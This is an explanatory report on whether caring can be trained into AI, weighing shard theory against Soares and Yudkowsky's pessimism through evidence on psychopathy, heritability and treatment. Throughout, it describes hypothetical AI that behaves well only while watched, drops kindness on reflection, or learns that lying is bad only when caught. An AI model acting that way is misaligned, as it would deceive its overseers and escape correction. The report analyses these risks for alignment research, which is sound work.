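# Psychopathy, cruelty to outsiders and corruption by power as evidence on whether caring can be trained

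## What is the dispute about human kindness and trained AI?

Alignment is the match between what an agent pursues and what is good for the people it affects. In artificial intelligence, the word also refers to what *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they find out afterwards, imperfectly, what it pursues.

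An AI could behave well without caring about anyone, just as a shop assistant can be polite to every customer only to earn a wage. Caring here means valuing another's welfare for its own sake. Good behavior without caring may be enough while people can watch an AI and correct it, but it is unreliable once the AI no longer needs their approval. So some alignment researchers hope that caring is trainable, meaning that a learning process can reliably produce it in an AI.

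Much of the evidence for and against the hope that AI can be trained to care comes from humans. Most people grow up caring about at least some others, though no engineer designed them to. But some people seem to care about nobody, most care more about their own side than about strangers, and people with unchecked power have often treated others badly. The current debate over how to interpret these facts took shape in 2022, in essays on internet forums used by AI alignment researchers.

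### Drives, rewards and learned wants

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that improves a score. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from numerical rewards the system receives after it acts, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that came before a high reward.

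Something similar seems to happen in brains, and Steven Byrnes (2025) defines terms for it in *Social drives 1*. Reward is a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating causes, not the cheese. An innate drive is a circuit that sends out such signals, and Byrnes places these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, below the cortex. Pain and hunger are examples, and he guesses that humans have dozens. A desire is learned. If a concept is active in a person's mind just before a reward arrives, the concept itself comes to seem good. Byrnes's examples are world peace and a nap. Nobody has an innate drive for world peace, yet people can want it as an end in itself.

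A person's "training" could therefore mean either the evolution that shaped human drives over many generations or the learning within one lifetime that builds desires on top of those drives. Much of the dispute is about which of the two resembles AI training.

Pessimists have often compared AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a 2022 forum post, recounts this argument but questions it, noting that many people stop using contraception because they want children. One commenter replied that almost any fertile man could father hundreds of children through sperm donation, but almost none try. This suggests that what people want is a poor match for what evolution selected for.

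Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thinks the comparison with evolution is the wrong one. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Pope said that the genome specifies how the brain's cortices begin, but that this includes little information about behaviour, so most of what a person ends up valuing has to come from learning. Pope's essay rejecting one well-known use of the evolutionary analogy won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

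### The argument from existing minds

Pope and Alex Turner had made the positive case in July 2022, in the opening essay of *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). They began with a simplified exercise that alignment researchers had set themselves, which was to design an AI that wants as much real diamond in the world as possible and cannot satisfy itself by tampering with its own diamond detector. The proposed answers drew on idealised mathematical agents with unlimited computing power. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds. Some actual sequence of causes, starting from a genome and an environment, must have led to that caring, whereas nobody could promise that any such sequence would lead to the idealised agents.

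The same reasoning applies to caring about people. Humans are the only general intelligences known to care about things in the world, so some mechanism must produce this caring, and researchers can study it.

Turner and Pope illustrated the point with a story about a visiting alien, who says its people dealt with the alignment problem some time ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, perhaps by something like reinforcement learning, with fairly crude rewards tied to what the machines could sense. Some of the machines even ended up with values like those of the human listener. The alien has forgotten how the method worked and won't vouch for it at higher levels of intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion of the machines to study. These protein computers are people. Turner and Pope claim that any alignment researcher given such machines would make it a top priority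 to find out how the aliens had got so far, and that researchers have neglected the evidence from people because people are so familiar.

Turner and Pope refuse to extrapolate from humans as a black box, that is, to predict how machines will behave from how people behave without asking what goes on inside. So they do not promise that AI will turn out kind because people do. They reject pessimistic predictions made this way too. "Power corrupts people, so it will corrupt an AI" is also an inference from outward behaviour, and it is no sounder than the optimistic version until someone knows why power corrupts people. Similarly, an observer who knew only that no bird can lift a ton might have ruled out cargo aircraft, even though the principles that keep a bird up also allow aircraft to carry far more than any bird could.

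This is hard to fault as a recommendation about where to look, but it is much weaker as a plan, because people can know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. For an engineer, the alien's forgetfulness is the most important part of the story.

Turner and Pope proposed shard theory to fill the gap. It holds that human values are context-triggered dispositions, or "shards", which reinforcement builds up during a lifetime. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example. When a friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them to spend time with the friend whenever the friend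 is nearby. On this view, a person has no single overall goal, only many such competing influences on what they do next. Kindness would be another of these influences, built by ordinary learning from fairly simple rewards.

By 2023 Pope was recommending more than studying how humans form values. Pope told AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through the same underlying process, as far as possible. Pope compared this to copying an old painting. A photograph reproduces everything the camera records more accurately than a human copyist can. But if the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint matters, the copyist gets those partly right without having thought of them, while the camera misses them. Because nobody has a complete list of what human values contain, Pope would rather repeat the process that forms them than try to specify them.

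The illustration assumes that training an AI is enough like raising a human for the AI to acquire the unlisted features too. Pope thinks it is. Brains learn mostly by predicting what their senses will detect next, and language models learn mostly by predicting text, with some reinforcement in both cases. The learning methods are similar, but the rewards may not be, and critics have focused on what human brains contribute besides a learning method.

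### Why Soares thinks niceness is unnatural

In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment, answered that niceness is unnatural. Soares was replying to Turner and Pope's essay and, more broadly, to a family of views, including shard theory, which hold that a young mind that grows up among other agents and is rewarded for playing nicely will tend to make kindness one of its core goals. As evidence for this position, Soares reported that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. Soares then gave four propositions against it.

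1. *There are many ways to do the work that kindness did.* Kindness spread because kind ancestors left more children, presumably by making alliances easier to form. A reputation for honesty can also make alliances easier. So can a mind that others are able to inspect. Two machines that could read each other's plans would have no need to be fond of each other.
2. *Human kindness is full of particular detail.* People adopt some of one another's aims, but how many, and for how long? How much cheating will they put up with, and of what sort? A different mind would settle such questions differently. Soares's example is that power corrupts humans in a way people have learned to watch for, while some slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody was watching for.
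3. *Empathy depends on quirks of human architecture.* People may model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone's pain sets off a little of one's own. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, and its model of a human may share no format with its model of itself.
4. *Reflection may destroy whatever kindness training produces.* Suppose an AI notices that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to people it cannot see. It could also resolve it by dropping the niceness. Soares adds a human case that runs in a happier direction: someone who enjoys sneering at an outgroup, but has a faint doubt about it, may on reflection give up the sneering, even though the enjoyment was always much louder than the doubt.

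The first two propositions count less against Turner and Pope than the others do, because they are mainly about what blind selection would produce if someone reran it with different creatures, which neither Turner nor Pope proposes to do. In the discussion under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, Pope granted that evolution may have produced a learning process that converges on niceness for odd reasons. But that process now exists, and people can study it without rerunning evolution, just as the Wright brothers built a plane without re-evolving birds. The first two propositions are therefore a strong objection to simply training an AI on useful tasks and hoping it comes to care, but a much weaker one to understanding the human mechanism and copying it on purpose.

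The two sides engage most directly on the third, which concerns the mechanism itself. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of how mammalian brains learn about reward, so it arises by default, without a special circuit. On his account, another's pain resembles one's own, so the learned badness of one's own pain spreads to it. *Against empathy-by-default* is a reply to this argument, and it points out that people easily hold different opinions of tofu and feta even though the two look alike. A brain that keeps learning can tell similar things apart when they have different consequences. Somebody else's stubbed toe sends no pain signal from one's own foot, so an aversion carried over from one's own pain should fade.

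Byrnes concludes that, in general, a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting actual reward. Sympathy would therefore last only if some innate drive kept producing reward signals when another person was happy or suffering. If that is right, a good upbringing would not be enough to give lasting sympathy to an AI that lacked the drive. But a developer could also learn from this account what to build, so it supports the pessimist on only part of the third proposition.

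The fourth proposition can also be answered, but only if caring is firmly in place before the mind starts to reflect. A mind that already valued other people's welfare would see losing that value as bad for those people, so it would have a reason to resolve its inconsistencies some other way. In 2022, neither side had evidence about whether caring would be firmly in place by then.

### Kindness as an accident

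Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, restated the pessimistic case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's thesis is that if humans build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book on the day it came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* He paraphrased its core argument as the claim that knowing a mind came from selection or training tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances, just as nobody looking at early humans would have predicted that people would want ice cream.

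In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. Expanding on Soares's third proposition, they guess that the wince originated in early hominids' need to predict one another, if only to know who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each hominid could use its own as a template for its neighbour's, which worked in much the same way. On this account, imagining being someone else was never fully separate from a hominid's own feelings, so it felt some of the pain it imagined. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a glorious accident and say that someone ought to write a book in its praise. An AI starts with neither a humanlike brain to use as a template for humans nor a human body.

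They also attribute part of human kindness to cultural luck. In their reading of the end of slavery, the idea that all people count equally owed much to a specifically Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, and they doubt that humanity was bound to reach it some other way. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* they consider the suggestion that developers might raise an AI as parents raise a child. Some children learn to be cruel and others to be kind, but they argue that human brains come predisposed to both, and that the same lessons would teach something else to a different sort of brain. They add that an AI doesn't acquire human traits by imitating human text, any more than it gets drunk by imitating a drunk. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* points out that nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but in only a few species do the young grow up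 to look after their parents.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for argument's sake that a superintelligence acquired a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" and spent a billionth of the universe on it. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might hold people for ever to the moral views of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations and expect nothing so recognisable. But the examples show why "some caring" is an unstable thing to hope for, because how the caring is directed matters as much as how much of it there is.

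Both sides argue from machines that imitate living things. Turner and Pope use the aeroplane, which has no feathers but stays up by the same principle as a bird. Yudkowsky and Soares use the robot arm, which lifts things well without blood. Both comparisons are accurate, but they bear on different questions. The robot arm shows that a capable AI could do without kindness, so nobody should expect an AI to be kind merely because it is capable. It does not rule out a developer deliberately making an AI kind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They expect that researchers could make the problem more solvable with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but they object that researchers have neither.

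### Three claims about people

Much of this dispute is about what happens inside machines. But the critics' case also depends on three claims about human beings, and psychologists and historians have long been collecting evidence on those.

The claim that caring is *fragile* is based on its absence in some people, including some who had an ordinary upbringing. If the human learning process sometimes fails to produce caring even in human brains, with human drives and human parents, copying that process seems an unreliable way to produce caring in anything else.

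The claim that caring is *selective* means that most people care more easily about friends and countrymen than about strangers or enemies. A commenter under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* extended this to other species, arguing that humans are nice to one another but much less so to weaker creatures, as the small number of vegans suggests. The commenter added that an AI that copied this pattern might treat people as people treat ants.

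The claim that caring is *conditional* means that decent behaviour weakens when the checks on it are removed. Most people live among others of roughly equal strength who can see what they do and retaliate, so what looks like caring may partly be prudence. Soares drew on this claim in remarking that power corrupts. An AI might face fewer checks from the start. Voudouris and colleagues note that social norms and institutional structures still do not constrain AI systems.

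If psychopathy, cruelty to outsiders and corruption by power are all real, how much they weaken Turner and Pope's argument depends on which of two conclusions one draws from the human case. The first is that some learning process has produced a mind that cares about others. This is an existence proof, an argument that something can be done because at least one case of it exists. It needs only one such mind, and a thousand psychopaths do not refute it, just as a thousand crashed gliders would not show that flight is impossible. The second conclusion is that the process reliably produces caring minds, meaning that all or nearly all of the minds it produces will care about others across the situations they meet. Every failure counts against this conclusion, and so does every situation in which a mind that used to care stops caring.

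The difference is large in practice. Suppose a training method produced an AI that cared about people in 99 of every 100 training runs. That would prove that caring AI can exist. But if developers used the method to train a hundred systems, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one system did not care would be about 63 per cent. Trainable caring, as defined above, is a claim of reliability. Turner and Pope's argument supports only the claim of existence, which is all they meant it to support, but readers who take comfort from it often assume that it also shows reliability. Pope has argued that the failures are themselves useful, because differences between people are clues to the mechanism. This report discusses that argument later.

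Human kindness works as an existence proof only if it includes the kind of caring that people would need from AI. Psychopathy doesn't undermine the proof, because other people do care. Cruelty to outsiders doesn't either, as long as some people care about strangers and animals that can do nothing for them. Corruption by power could undermine it, because people would need a very powerful AI to keep caring when nobody is able to enforce it. If human caring always gave way under those conditions, humans would provide no example of what Turner and Pope want to copy.

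## Does psychopathy show that caring needs more than a good upbringing?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. People who have it can hold jobs, make plans and work out what others are thinking, and some had ordinary parents. If general learning ability and a decent home were enough to produce caring, these people should care about others, and by most accounts they don't. Steven Byrnes concludes that caring rests on particular innate drives, which an AI would lack unless someone built them in. His conclusion depends on what psychopaths lack and why they lack it, and psychologists still disagree about both.

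### Hare's checklist

In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as outwardly normal, often charming people who felt no remorse and could not love. Only some were criminals. The psychologist Robert Hare kept much of this description but developed his test on prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. His test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is now the standard. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Most researchers treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, though some use 25.

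*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) describes four groups of items. Four items are interpersonal, such as superficial charm and pathological lying. Four are affective: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. Five concern lifestyle, such as impulsivity and living off other people, and five concern antisocial conduct, such as juvenile delinquency. Promiscuity and a string of short marriages add to the total but belong to no group.

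Only the affective items deal directly with missing feeling, and together they add at most 8 points. A person could therefore score zero on all of them and still reach 32, which is over the cutoff. That must be rare, since the groups of items correlate, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a person cares about no one. Researchers who compare "psychopaths" with other people are comparing high totals with low ones, and some of the high totals come largely from a criminal record.

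There is no natural break at a score of 30 either, because psychopathic traits vary by degrees across the whole population. Ene and colleagues recommend thinking of everyone as psychopathic to a greater or lesser degree. A cutoff is more useful to a court, which has to reach a decision, than to anyone who wants to count the people in whom caring failed to develop.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary widely. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5 per cent of the general population have psychopathy. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent. The combined rate was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R or its 12-item screening version, and 5.4 per cent in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

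It would be easy to conclude that the questionnaires exaggerate. But it also mattered whom the researchers had sampled, and once Sanz-García and colleagues took that into account, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. They set their results beside earlier figures for prisoners:

| Group | Share classed as psychopathic |
|---|---|
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
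| Staff of certain companies and organisations | 12.9% |
| Women in the general population | 2.9% |
| Men in the general population | 7.9% |
| Female prisoners, North America | 10.3% |
| Male prisoners, North America | 15.7% |
| Homicide offenders | 27.8% |

The figure for companies comes from only three studies with 668 people in total. The 1.2 per cent figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0 to 3.7 per cent. Neither figure can be treated as the failure rate of human upbringing, or used to ask whether developers could accept the same rate in AI, because the estimates are too imprecise and measure something other than the absence of caring.

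### What seems to be missing

People use "empathy" for two abilities. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels, with or without sharing the feeling. Affective empathy means feeling some of it oneself. A swindler needs cognitive empathy, and on the usual account psychopaths have plenty of it but lack affective empathy. Byrnes argues that an intelligent agent can model a person the way a good mechanic models an engine, well enough to make it do almost anything, without caring about it. In his view, social instincts mostly affect what people want and have little effect on how capable they are.

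A brain-scanning experiment reported in 2013 by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues complicates the usual account. They showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison subjects short films of one hand touching another, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. They also scanned the participants while an experimenter touched their hands in similar ways, to find the brain regions that respond when a person is touched like this. When the participants simply watched the films, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the gap between the groups shrank markedly.

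The offenders therefore seem to have been able to share other people's feelings, but they seldom did so unless asked. The study was small, and a brain response to someone's hand being slapped is not the same as concern for that person. Someone might share a victim's fear on request and feel no wish to relieve it. Still, the result makes it harder to explain psychopathy as a complete inability to share feelings. These men may have lacked a reason to pay the right sort of attention.

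Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked about motives more directly. They gave 505 people, recruited online and mostly American, a 28-item questionnaire on psychopathic traits and a 23-item questionnaire on what they enjoy in dealing with others. People with more psychopathic traits said they enjoyed cruel and callous behaviour more (a correlation of .70), agreeing with statements such as "I enjoy embarrassing others". They also said they enjoyed being kind and fair less (a correlation of −.45). Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern inverted social reward.

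The correlation of .70 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both questionnaires ask people to describe their own callousness and so partly measure the same thing. This objection applies less to the result for kindness, but a correlation of −.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how much people enjoy being kind. The participants were also not offenders, and few of them would have come near a clinical cutoff. Still, the study suggests that callous people differ from others in what they find rewarding, which is where Byrnes's theory places the problem.

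Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths doubt that there is much of a deficit to explain. In *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* (2020), they reviewed research on people with high checklist scores and found weak support for all three claims in the title. They argue that comparisons between high and low scorers often find no clear difference in empathy, and that textbooks have repeated the claim of a profound deficit far more confidently than the evidence supports.

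The design of the studies explains some of the missing differences. Small studies miss real differences, and the comparison group often consists of other prisoners, who may not be very empathetic themselves. Many of the tests ask people to name the emotion in a photograph, which a skilled manipulator ought to do well. But these points aren't positive evidence that a deficit exists. The challenge weakens any argument that treats psychopaths as a clean natural experiment, a group of people identical to everyone else except for one absent feeling.

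It weakens the claim that some people don't care less than it might seem, because valuing another person's welfare differs from feeling what that person feels. A surgeon can care about a patient without feeling the patient's pain, and a torturer may feel much of his victim's pain and continue. If a man repeatedly ruins people who trusted him and is sorry only that he was caught, his behavior is evidence about what he values, whatever he scores on an empathy test.

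### Inherited risk and warm parents

Researchers who study children avoid the word "psychopath" and instead refer to callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. Essi Viding, James Blair, Terrie Moffitt and Robert Plomin (2005) used teachers' ratings to study these traits in 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar environments, the extra similarity suggests that genes influence the trait.

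Viding and colleagues concluded that genetic differences accounted for 67 per cent of the gap in callous-unemotional traits between the most callous children and the average child. Among children with marked antisocial behaviour who were also callous, the genetic share of the antisocial behaviour was 81 per cent, and the family environment that twins share made no detectable contribution. Among antisocial children without callous traits, the genetic share was only 30 per cent, and the shared environment accounted for 34 per cent. Two children who hit classmates may therefore do so for quite different reasons. Across a larger set of studies, Ene and colleagues put the heritability of psychopathy at 40 to 60 per cent.

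An adoption study suggests that upbringing matters too, although these numbers alone seem to give it little role. Parents who raise their biological children give them both genes and a home, and adoption separates the two. Luke Hyde, Rebecca Waller and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adoptive families. Children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, even though most had little or no contact with those mothers. Children showed less of this behaviour if their adoptive mothers had responded to them with more praise and encouragement at 18 months. The inherited risk had much less effect when the adoptive mother gave a great deal of positive reinforcement.

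Ene and colleagues describe a similar interaction, found in a 2015 study by Kevin Beaver and others. Infants with an easy temperament were the most likely to develop the emotional traits of psychopathy by adolescence if their parents were insensitive, and the least likely if their parents were sensitive. This may be because a calm baby makes few demands and so gets less from an inattentive parent, but that is a guess. Several scholars have also argued that childhood maltreatment contributes to psychopathy. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (2021) notes that they disagree about its role in the emotional traits as opposed to the impulsive and antisocial ones.

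The twin and adoption results can be reconciled because the large genetic percentage from a twin study can include a real effect of parenting. Suppose warm parenting helps only children who carry a genetic risk. The standard twin calculation will then count the benefit as genetic, because identical twins share both the risk and the parent, while fraternal twins share the parent but only some of the risk.

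Hyde's study looked at callous behaviour in two-year-olds, such as showing no sign of guilt after misbehaving, but most toddlers who behave this way will not become psychopaths. It also shows only that warm parenting reduces a risk, not that it reliably produces a caring adult.

### What heritability leaves open

Heritability is a ratio of variances:

heritability = genetic variance in a trait ÷ total variance in the trait

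A heritability estimate applies to a particular population in a particular environment. A figure of 67 per cent does not mean, as people often assume, that two thirds of a trait is fixed at birth. Genes direct the growth of human feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because almost everyone who has fewer lost one through an accident or some other event unrelated to genes. Heritability can also rise when the environment changes. If a country starts feeding all its children properly, differences in diet shrink, and genes account for more of the remaining differences in height, although food matters to growth as much as before.

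A trait can therefore be highly heritable and still be treatable. Phenylketonuria, for example, is a genetic disorder that can cause severe intellectual disability, but it can be treated effectively with a special diet begun in infancy. Viding's estimate of 67 per cent applies to differences in callousness among British children, given the homes and schools they had. It doesn't predict the effect of an upbringing that none of them received.

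The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin has tried something of that kind with teenage boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons could not manage. Its staff reasoned that harsh punishment had only made such boys more defiant, so they rate each boy's conduct continually and quickly reward improvement with extra privileges, alongside intensive therapy. Michael Caldwell and Gregory Van Rybroek (2005) followed 248 young offenders for about four and a half years after release. Of the 101 treated at Mendota, 64 per cent offended again, compared with 97 per cent of the 147 who had gone through ordinary juvenile institutions. For violent offences the figures were 36 and 60 per cent. The comparison group had killed 16 people and the Mendota group none.

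The boys were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Caldwell and Van Rybroek adjusted for the differences they could measure, but the groups may have differed in other ways. In a 2006 study, Caldwell, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues studied only boys with marked psychopathic features, 141 in all, and again found that violent reoffending over two years was lower among those treated at Mendota. That result counts against the old view, which Ene and colleagues repeat, that psychopathy is particularly unresponsive to treatment.

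The Mendota arrest records can't show whether the boys came to care about other people, though, because they measure only what the boys did. A boy who had come to care would stay out of trouble, but so would a boy who had learned that he gained more from cooperation than from defiance. A programme built on prompt rewards for good conduct might teach boys what benefits them at least as readily as it teaches them to care. The difference hardly matters to the people the boys might otherwise have attacked, but it matters a great deal to somebody training an AI that may one day have no need to cooperate.

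### Why selection has not removed psychopathy

If genes contribute to psychopathy, and psychopathy makes people bad friends and unreliable parents, we would expect natural selection to have made it much rarer. Ene and colleagues assess two explanations for why it persists.

The more popular explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which the benefit of a trait depends on how many others have it. A cheat does well in a population of trusting cooperators. As cheats multiply, they meet one another more often and people get better at spotting them, so cheating stops being an advantage. Selection would then keep cheats rare without eliminating them. Nate Soares's remark that sociopaths have not taken over, because people learn to detect them, fits this account. So do a prevalence of a few per cent and experiments in which people with psychopathic traits deceive others convincingly and cooperate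 less in games that reward selfishness.

Ene and colleagues are not persuaded. The textbook examples of such strategies come from animals like the bluegill sunfish, in which large males guard nests and a distinct type of small "sneaker" male darts in to fertilise eggs. Psychopathic traits instead form a continuum and develop from many genes interacting with many circumstances. Biologists have also found little evidence of similar cheating types in highly social species.

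The other explanation comes from life history theory, which concerns how organisms divide their effort between growth, survival and reproduction. On this view, someone who grows up amid danger and instability does better to reproduce early and invest little in each relationship, and psychopathy is an extreme version of that strategy. This fits the evidence that early adversity matters. But the theory originally explained differences between species, and researchers dispute whether it applies to differences between people. Ene and colleagues find signs of trade-offs: psychopathic traits are linked to more offspring but to earlier death and poorer care. They think the balance depends on the surrounding society.

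How much we can learn about training from psychopathy depends on whether it is a breakdown or an evolved strategy. If it is a breakdown, the human process for producing caring has gone wrong. If evolution kept it because it sometimes helps people reproduce, that process did not evolve to produce caring in everyone, and its failures are partly a matter of design. An AI developer who wanted caring every time would not have to copy that part of the design. The evolutionary evidence is too thin to choose between these accounts, which is another reason not to use the prevalence figures as a forecast for AI training.

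### Miller's objection to shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based shard theory, the optimists' account of human values, on the assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out random, with only fairly crude innate rewards to build on. In *The heritability of human values* (October 2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and argued that behaviour genetics had already refuted it.

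Miller's evidence included a 2015 analysis of twin research covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of .49 and typically a negligible effect of shared family environment. Political and religious attitudes are heritable, and so are psychopathic traits, which he interpreted as placing a lower value on other people's suffering. He put particular weight on how heritability changes with age. He argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped the rest, heritability should fall as experience accumulates, but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful, kind behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

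Pope replied that he was surprised to be taken for a believer in the blank slate, since his rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes have their effect. A baby's brain has no concept of death. When the child learns the concept, the neurons that encode it will differ somewhat from person to person, so the genome cannot specify which neurons to connect to fear. If genes do make people afraid of death, they must do it indirectly, through rewards and biases that shape what the child learns. The same would be true for a concept like "another person's welfare".

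Miller answered that the same reasoning would also rule out spines and retinas, which genomes reliably build without any access to the finished structure. One commenter thought Miller had mistaken a claim about how a brain develops for a claim about what evolution can select. Evolution can certainly favour people who avoid death, but that doesn't explain how the preference gets into each new brain. Babies are born with a blink reflex, which suggests a circuit built to a fixed recipe. They aren't born wanting dollar bills, though most adults want them, and an abstract fear of death seems more like the desire for dollar bills than like the blink reflex.

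Byrnes, who had supplied much of the neuroscience behind shard theory, also thought it unsurprising that heritability rises with age. On his account, genetic differences come to show through learning. For example, a child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing will not be an authoritarian if they grow up without hearing any. By forty, the same person has met many more people and ideas, has kept what suited them and dropped what didn't, and now resembles an identical twin who did the same elsewhere.

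Miller's evidence is therefore consistent with both theories. Kindness would be heritable if genes built it directly into the brain, but also if they set the strength of the rewards from which people learn to be kind. Miller notes that behaviour geneticists study what causes variation in a trait, not how the trait develops, which is what shard theory tries to explain.

He does give reason to doubt that the innate rewards are "crude", however. If people differ from birth in how strongly they respond to others, and those differences shape their morals, the innate rewards must strongly influence moral development. Byrnes agrees, and estimates that a description of the human reward system would fill perhaps thousands of lines of code, against millions or billions for everything an adult has learned to want. A team of engineers could write thousands of lines, but they could also get them badly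 wrong, especially when nobody has the original to copy.

### Would an AI lack the drives?

Byrnes proposes what some of those lines contain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he calls the part of the brain that houses the innate drives the "Steering Subsystem". He thinks one circuit in it produces much of human social life, through rewards that he names separately. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us, and unpleasant when they think badly of us.

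In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes describes Approval Reward as also arriving when a person merely imagines what a friend would think, which probably happens thousands of times a day for most people. In this theory, that is why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing that it has followed a rule. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, and would have no reason to follow them when the owner wasn't looking.

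Byrnes uses psychopaths, whom he usually calls sociopaths, as his human example of life without these rewards. He suspects that the root cause is low physiological arousal, meaning that their bodies react weakly to events that would make other people's hearts race. In his model, arousal multiplies the social rewards, so someone with very low arousal gets only a weak signal from another person's pain or approval. Hunger doesn't depend on this multiplier, so psychopaths feel it as strongly as anyone else. *Social drives 1* describes how most people can dampen their sympathy by looking away or by seeing the sufferer as an enemy, but on this account a psychopath has little sympathy in the first place.

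Byrnes argues that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers write one into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Such a system searches for whatever actions best achieve its objective. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, he adds that this search tends to turn harmless-sounding rules into ruthless ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution prevented this in most humans by giving them social instincts. Byrnes grants that today's language models behave partly as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned by imitating people who do, but he expects that a superintelligence would have to go beyond imitation.

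The secure part of this argument is that intelligence does not guarantee caring. One intelligent, callous person is enough to establish this, so it doesn't matter here whether the true prevalence of psychopathy is 1 per cent or 5. Anyone who hopes that a sufficiently clever AI will be good simply because it is clever has to explain why such people are not counterexamples.

The claim that psychopaths lack these rewards is much less secure. Byrnes presents the circuit as a hypothesis, and no one has identified the neurons that would make it up. The questionnaire study by Foulkes and colleagues also fits his account less well than it first appears to. Besides cruelty and kindness, they asked how much people enjoy admiration, meaning flattery, being liked and getting attention. If psychopaths had little Approval Reward, people with more psychopathic traits should enjoy admiration less, but the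 correlation was .05, close to zero. In a second study, with 110 people, those with more manipulative traits reacted relatively faster to a Facebook "Like" symbol than to a pound sign, so if anything they seemed keen on approval.

Byrnes could answer that enjoying flattery is different from wanting to deserve it when alone, and that hardly any of these participants were psychopaths. Both replies are reasonable, but his claim that psychopaths lack Approval Reward would still rest largely on anecdote, such as the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths readily play for pity, a tactic that hurts most people's pride a little. The enjoyment of cruelty is also hard to explain on his account. He traces compassion and spite to the same circuit, so weak arousal should make a person indifferent to a victim's distress. He does allow for a separate drive to feel feared, which might explain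 the enjoyment.

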